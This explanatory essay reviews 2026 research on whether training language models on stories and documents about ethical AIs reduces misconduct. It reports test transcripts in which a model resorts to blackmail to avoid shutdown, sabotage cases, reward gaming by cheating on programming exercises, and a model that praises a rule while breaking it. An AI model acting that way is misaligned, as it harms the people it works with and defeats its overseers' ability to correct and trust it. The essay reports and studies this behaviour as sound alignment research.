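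Quixote followed its stories because it earned points for doing so. A language model trained on stories learns only to predict the next word, and its developers have to hope that it will later behave like the better characters. One reason for hope is that a story can include a character's reasons as well as his actions. For instance, a story about a waiter who takes back a burnt hamburger can include his belief that charging for it would be wrong.

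Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested this idea in *Teaching Claude Why*. Their main tests put a model in a fictional dilemma where it could protect itself or achieve an assigned goal by wronging someone, and models sometimes did so. In one transcript, a model acknowledged that its plan might count as blackmail, then went ahead because a shutdown would stop it from pursuing its goal. The plan depended on knowing what the victim feared, so the model hadn't failed to understand him.

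For the first story experiment, the researchers used Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should think and behave. They gave it to a model that had only learned to predict text and had that model write stories about an AI that lived up to it. They then trained a similar model on 14 million tokens of these stories, followed by ordinary conversations so that it could act as an assistant. It misbehaved significantly less than a model trained without the stories, although the stories weren't about blackmail or anything else in the tests.

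Another experiment used about 12,000 stories (30 million tokens) whose characters showed what the researchers called good "mental health". The characters set boundaries, dealt with self-criticism and stayed calm in difficult conversations, while the narrator described their thoughts and feelings. Many of the stories were about ordinary conversations with users. When the researchers added the stories to a collection of other documents, mostly about the constitution, misconduct fell by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. A rate of 20%, for example, would fall to between about 7% and 15%.

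A large collection of documents and stories reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, which is still high. This result doesn't show how much the stories contributed. Larger collections of documents also tended to work better, so some of the benefit of adding stories may have come from adding more text of any suitable kind.

### Right actions and good reasons

In a separate comparison, Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on conversations and simulated tasks instead of stories. One set showed an assistant facing dilemmas much like those in the tests and always declining to do wrong. For a second version of this set, the researchers temporarily instructed the assistant to value honesty, openness and human judgement, which led it to discuss its ethical reasons more often. In a third set, the assistant faced no dilemmas itself but gave thoughtful advice to people facing difficult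 choices. The table shows the average rate of misconduct over three tests.

| Training material | Approximate amount | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| No extra material | None | 22% |
| Assistant declines to do wrong | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Assistant declines and more often explains its ethical reasons | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More of the same, with reasons | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Assistant advises a person with a dilemma | 3 million tokens | 1% |

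The advice worked as well as the largest set of near-copies of the tests, with about 1/28 as much text. It also did better on a broader automated check for misbehavior. This is good evidence that the model learned something more general than how to pass these tests.

The quality of the advice mattered a lot. The researchers had Claude rewrite each answer to fit the constitution more closely. Without this step, misconduct was 19%.

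These results support the idea that reasons help, but the temporary instructions could have changed the answers in other ways. The comparison also provides little evidence about stories in particular, since an assistant can explain its reasons in a conversation. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that demonstrations and principles work best together.

They also checked whether the benefits would last through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward. The benefits of the constitution documents did last, but this was a fairly gentle test because the tasks were meant to make the model less harmful anyway.

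### Playing the part of an AI

Kutasov and colleagues think the bad behavior came from a gap in safety training. Claude 4's safety training consisted mostly of conversations, with no practice at using tools to carry out tasks. When a test put the model in an unfamiliar situation, it treated the description as the opening of a dramatic story. It then behaved like the AI characters in its earlier training text, and in science fiction such characters often turn on people. On this account, the new stories worked by changing the model's idea of how an AI character behaves.

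The researchers found some support for this in a test involving sabotage, where Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Safety training had apparently tied good behavior partly to the Claude character. But the model also misbehaved fairly often as Claude, so the name can't fully explain the misbehavior.

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) develop this idea into a general account of AI assistants. They propose that a language model learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the assistant. In their view, a person talking to the assistant is dealing with something like a character in a story the model is writing.

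On this account, a model can understand what people want without acting on it. The same model could write about a waiter who replaces John's burnt hamburger and another who insists that the chef meant it to be black. Writing either character well requires an understanding of what John wants. The internal features that track a story's central character fit this account, but they don't show that a model treats itself as such a character.

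In a summary of the proposal, *Persona selection model*, Anthropic expressed two doubts. Later training might give a model goals of its own, apart from those of the character it plays, and the proposal might become less accurate as developers make that training longer and more intensive. In either case, stories about kind AIs could improve how the character behaves without changing the model's own goals.

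### What the stories leave open

Kutasov and colleagues' stories are about how AI characters should behave. The experiments didn't test whether reading them made a model better at working out what people want. The main tests measured whether the model refrained from serious wrongs, which Carlsmith thinks matters more for safety than sharing people's long-term aims. But a model that refrains from serious wrongs may still do ordinary tasks badly.

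The researchers also don't know which feature of the stories made the difference. They consider the characters' psychological health important, but say that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked. If so, the careful narration of thoughts and feelings may have added little.

They also don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to game its rewards. If a programming exercise gives full marks to code that cheats, training will encourage cheating, whatever the model has read about honest AIs. Good results on known tests also may not carry over to new ones. In a follow-up, Anthropic reported progress on the original blackmail tests but found concerning behavior in many other simulated settings.

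### Plain statements and fiction

Other researchers have tried to change models' behavior with writing about AI, and their results are mixed. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on 500 billion tokens of text, changing only the material about AI. They then asked each model thousands of questions, each describing an imaginary situation with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving people or seeking power. For some models, about 1% of the training text was extra documents that matched the questions based on articles but not those based on textbooks. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

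| Writing about AI in the training text | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| The usual amount | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Choosing at random would give 50%, so the model trained on ordinary text had only a slight preference for good behavior. The documents about well-behaved AIs created a strong preference, which carried over to the textbook questions. Much of the difference lasted after Tice and colleagues trained the models to be assistants. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

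Tice and colleagues found that longer fiction was far less effective than the documents that matched the test questions. One collection retold well-known plots with a helpful AI added. Aaron's *Silicon Morality Plays* describes 5,000 such novels, including a *Huckleberry Finn* with an AI companion who never turns evil. Another collection was about benevolent beings with an invented name, and the researchers told the model that it was one of these beings. This second approach helped somewhat.

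The comparison is unfair to fiction, because the stories weren't about the kind of high-stakes choice in the tests and devoted many words to plot and scenery. The more effective documents included science-fiction passages and film summaries as well as articles, so fiction itself wasn't necessarily the problem.

*Special Persona Training* describes the second experiment from the perspective of the people who produced its stories. They had produced 40,000 stories about the benevolent beings, with settings ranging from ancient Egypt to the Great Depression. The post's author called the result mildly positive but became more pessimistic about fiction, because dense, repetitive statements that the beings were always good seemed to work better. The author suggested next trying something closer to a television programme for toddlers.

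### Good examples and bad ones

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested Tice and colleagues' documents on a more capable model, about the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025. The researchers trained one copy of the model on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs, another on the same number about badly behaved ones, and a third on neither. They then trained all three on mathematics, programming and other reasoning tasks, without any safety training.

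On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller. In more varied conversations, the good and bad examples mostly had similar effects, and both copies did at least as well as the one without documents. But the good examples helped more on the blackmail test, and the bad ones helped more on another test. When the copies had to act by themselves, all three had about the same average score.

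The researchers suggested that both kinds of document may have drawn the model's attention to the possibility of misconduct. The result counts against the idea that models simply adopt the characters they read about, because the copy trained on bad examples should then have behaved worse. It counts less against Anthropic's results, which came from different material and from models also trained on ordinary conversations.

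### When later training disagrees

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, made it easier to distinguish a model's knowledge from its behaviour. Their models chose ships for an imaginary trading company. The researchers trained some models on documents about dispatchers who followed a charter of rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximised profit. They then gave all the models 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice.

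When the motives later conflicted, a model trained on the charter followed it 90% of the time, and one trained on profit chose profit 92% of the time. So the documents determined which motive each model learned from the same examples. But when the researchers changed 2% of the examples to favor profit over the charter, the charter-trained model followed the charter only 13% of the time. It could still explain the charter and, when asked, endorsed the rules about as often as before.

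An employee whose manager put profit first 164 times might draw the same conclusion and still praise the rules. The test also used an invented world with simple motives. Even so, it clearly shows a system that knows a rule, approves of it in conversation and doesn't follow it. In a version with reinforcement learning, a model sometimes quoted the charter in its written reasoning before choosing profit.

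Rules that the later examples never demonstrated were also harder to teach. The charter documents raised compliance with such rules from 19% to 53% in the larger of two models and from 26% to 37% in the smaller. The improvement shrank when Baines and colleagues replaced the documents' demonstrations of those rules with general descriptions. Stories may have an advantage here, since they usually show someone acting on a principle.

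Models that learn to cheat on programming exercises, a form of reward gaming, can start to behave badly in unrelated situations, perhaps because they associate cheating with being bad. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained a model on about 56,000 documents that presented such cheating as a useful way to find faults in the exercises. The model then spoke more favorably about cheating and defended this view when challenged.

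If the model had fully accepted that view, learning to cheat shouldn't have made it behave worse in other ways. But after it learned to cheat, its misconduct scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that learned to cheat without reading the documents. A short instruction during training that cheating was acceptable did prevent the wider misconduct.

In another experiment, documents linked cheating to particular ethical opinions, and models that learned to cheat then expressed those opinions. Jose and Stastny concluded that documents can create a new association more easily than override an old one. If models have already learned from fiction to associate AIs with betrayal, stories about trustworthy AIs may have to override that association.

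### Understanding or character

These experiments suggest that stories can change which character a model adopts, at least in the situations Anthropic tested. They provide very little evidence that stories improve a model's understanding of what people want. A model already trained on an enormous amount of human writing probably learns little about people from 12,000 more stories, and the model that threatened its victim already had enough knowledge of him to make the threat.

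The constitution documents did teach new facts, and Kutasov and colleagues found that models that remembered the constitution better also behaved better, but more training could have improved both. The researchers also noticed that models gave different answers about what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, so the models had learned about the character without fully adopting it.

A better experiment would measure understanding and conduct separately, before and after a model trains on stories. If the model predicted what John wanted equally well both times, but only replaced his burnt hamburgers after training, the stories would have changed only its character. Researchers could then test how firmly it had adopted that character by rewarding it for serving more customers an hour and checking whether it still replaced burnt hamburgers.
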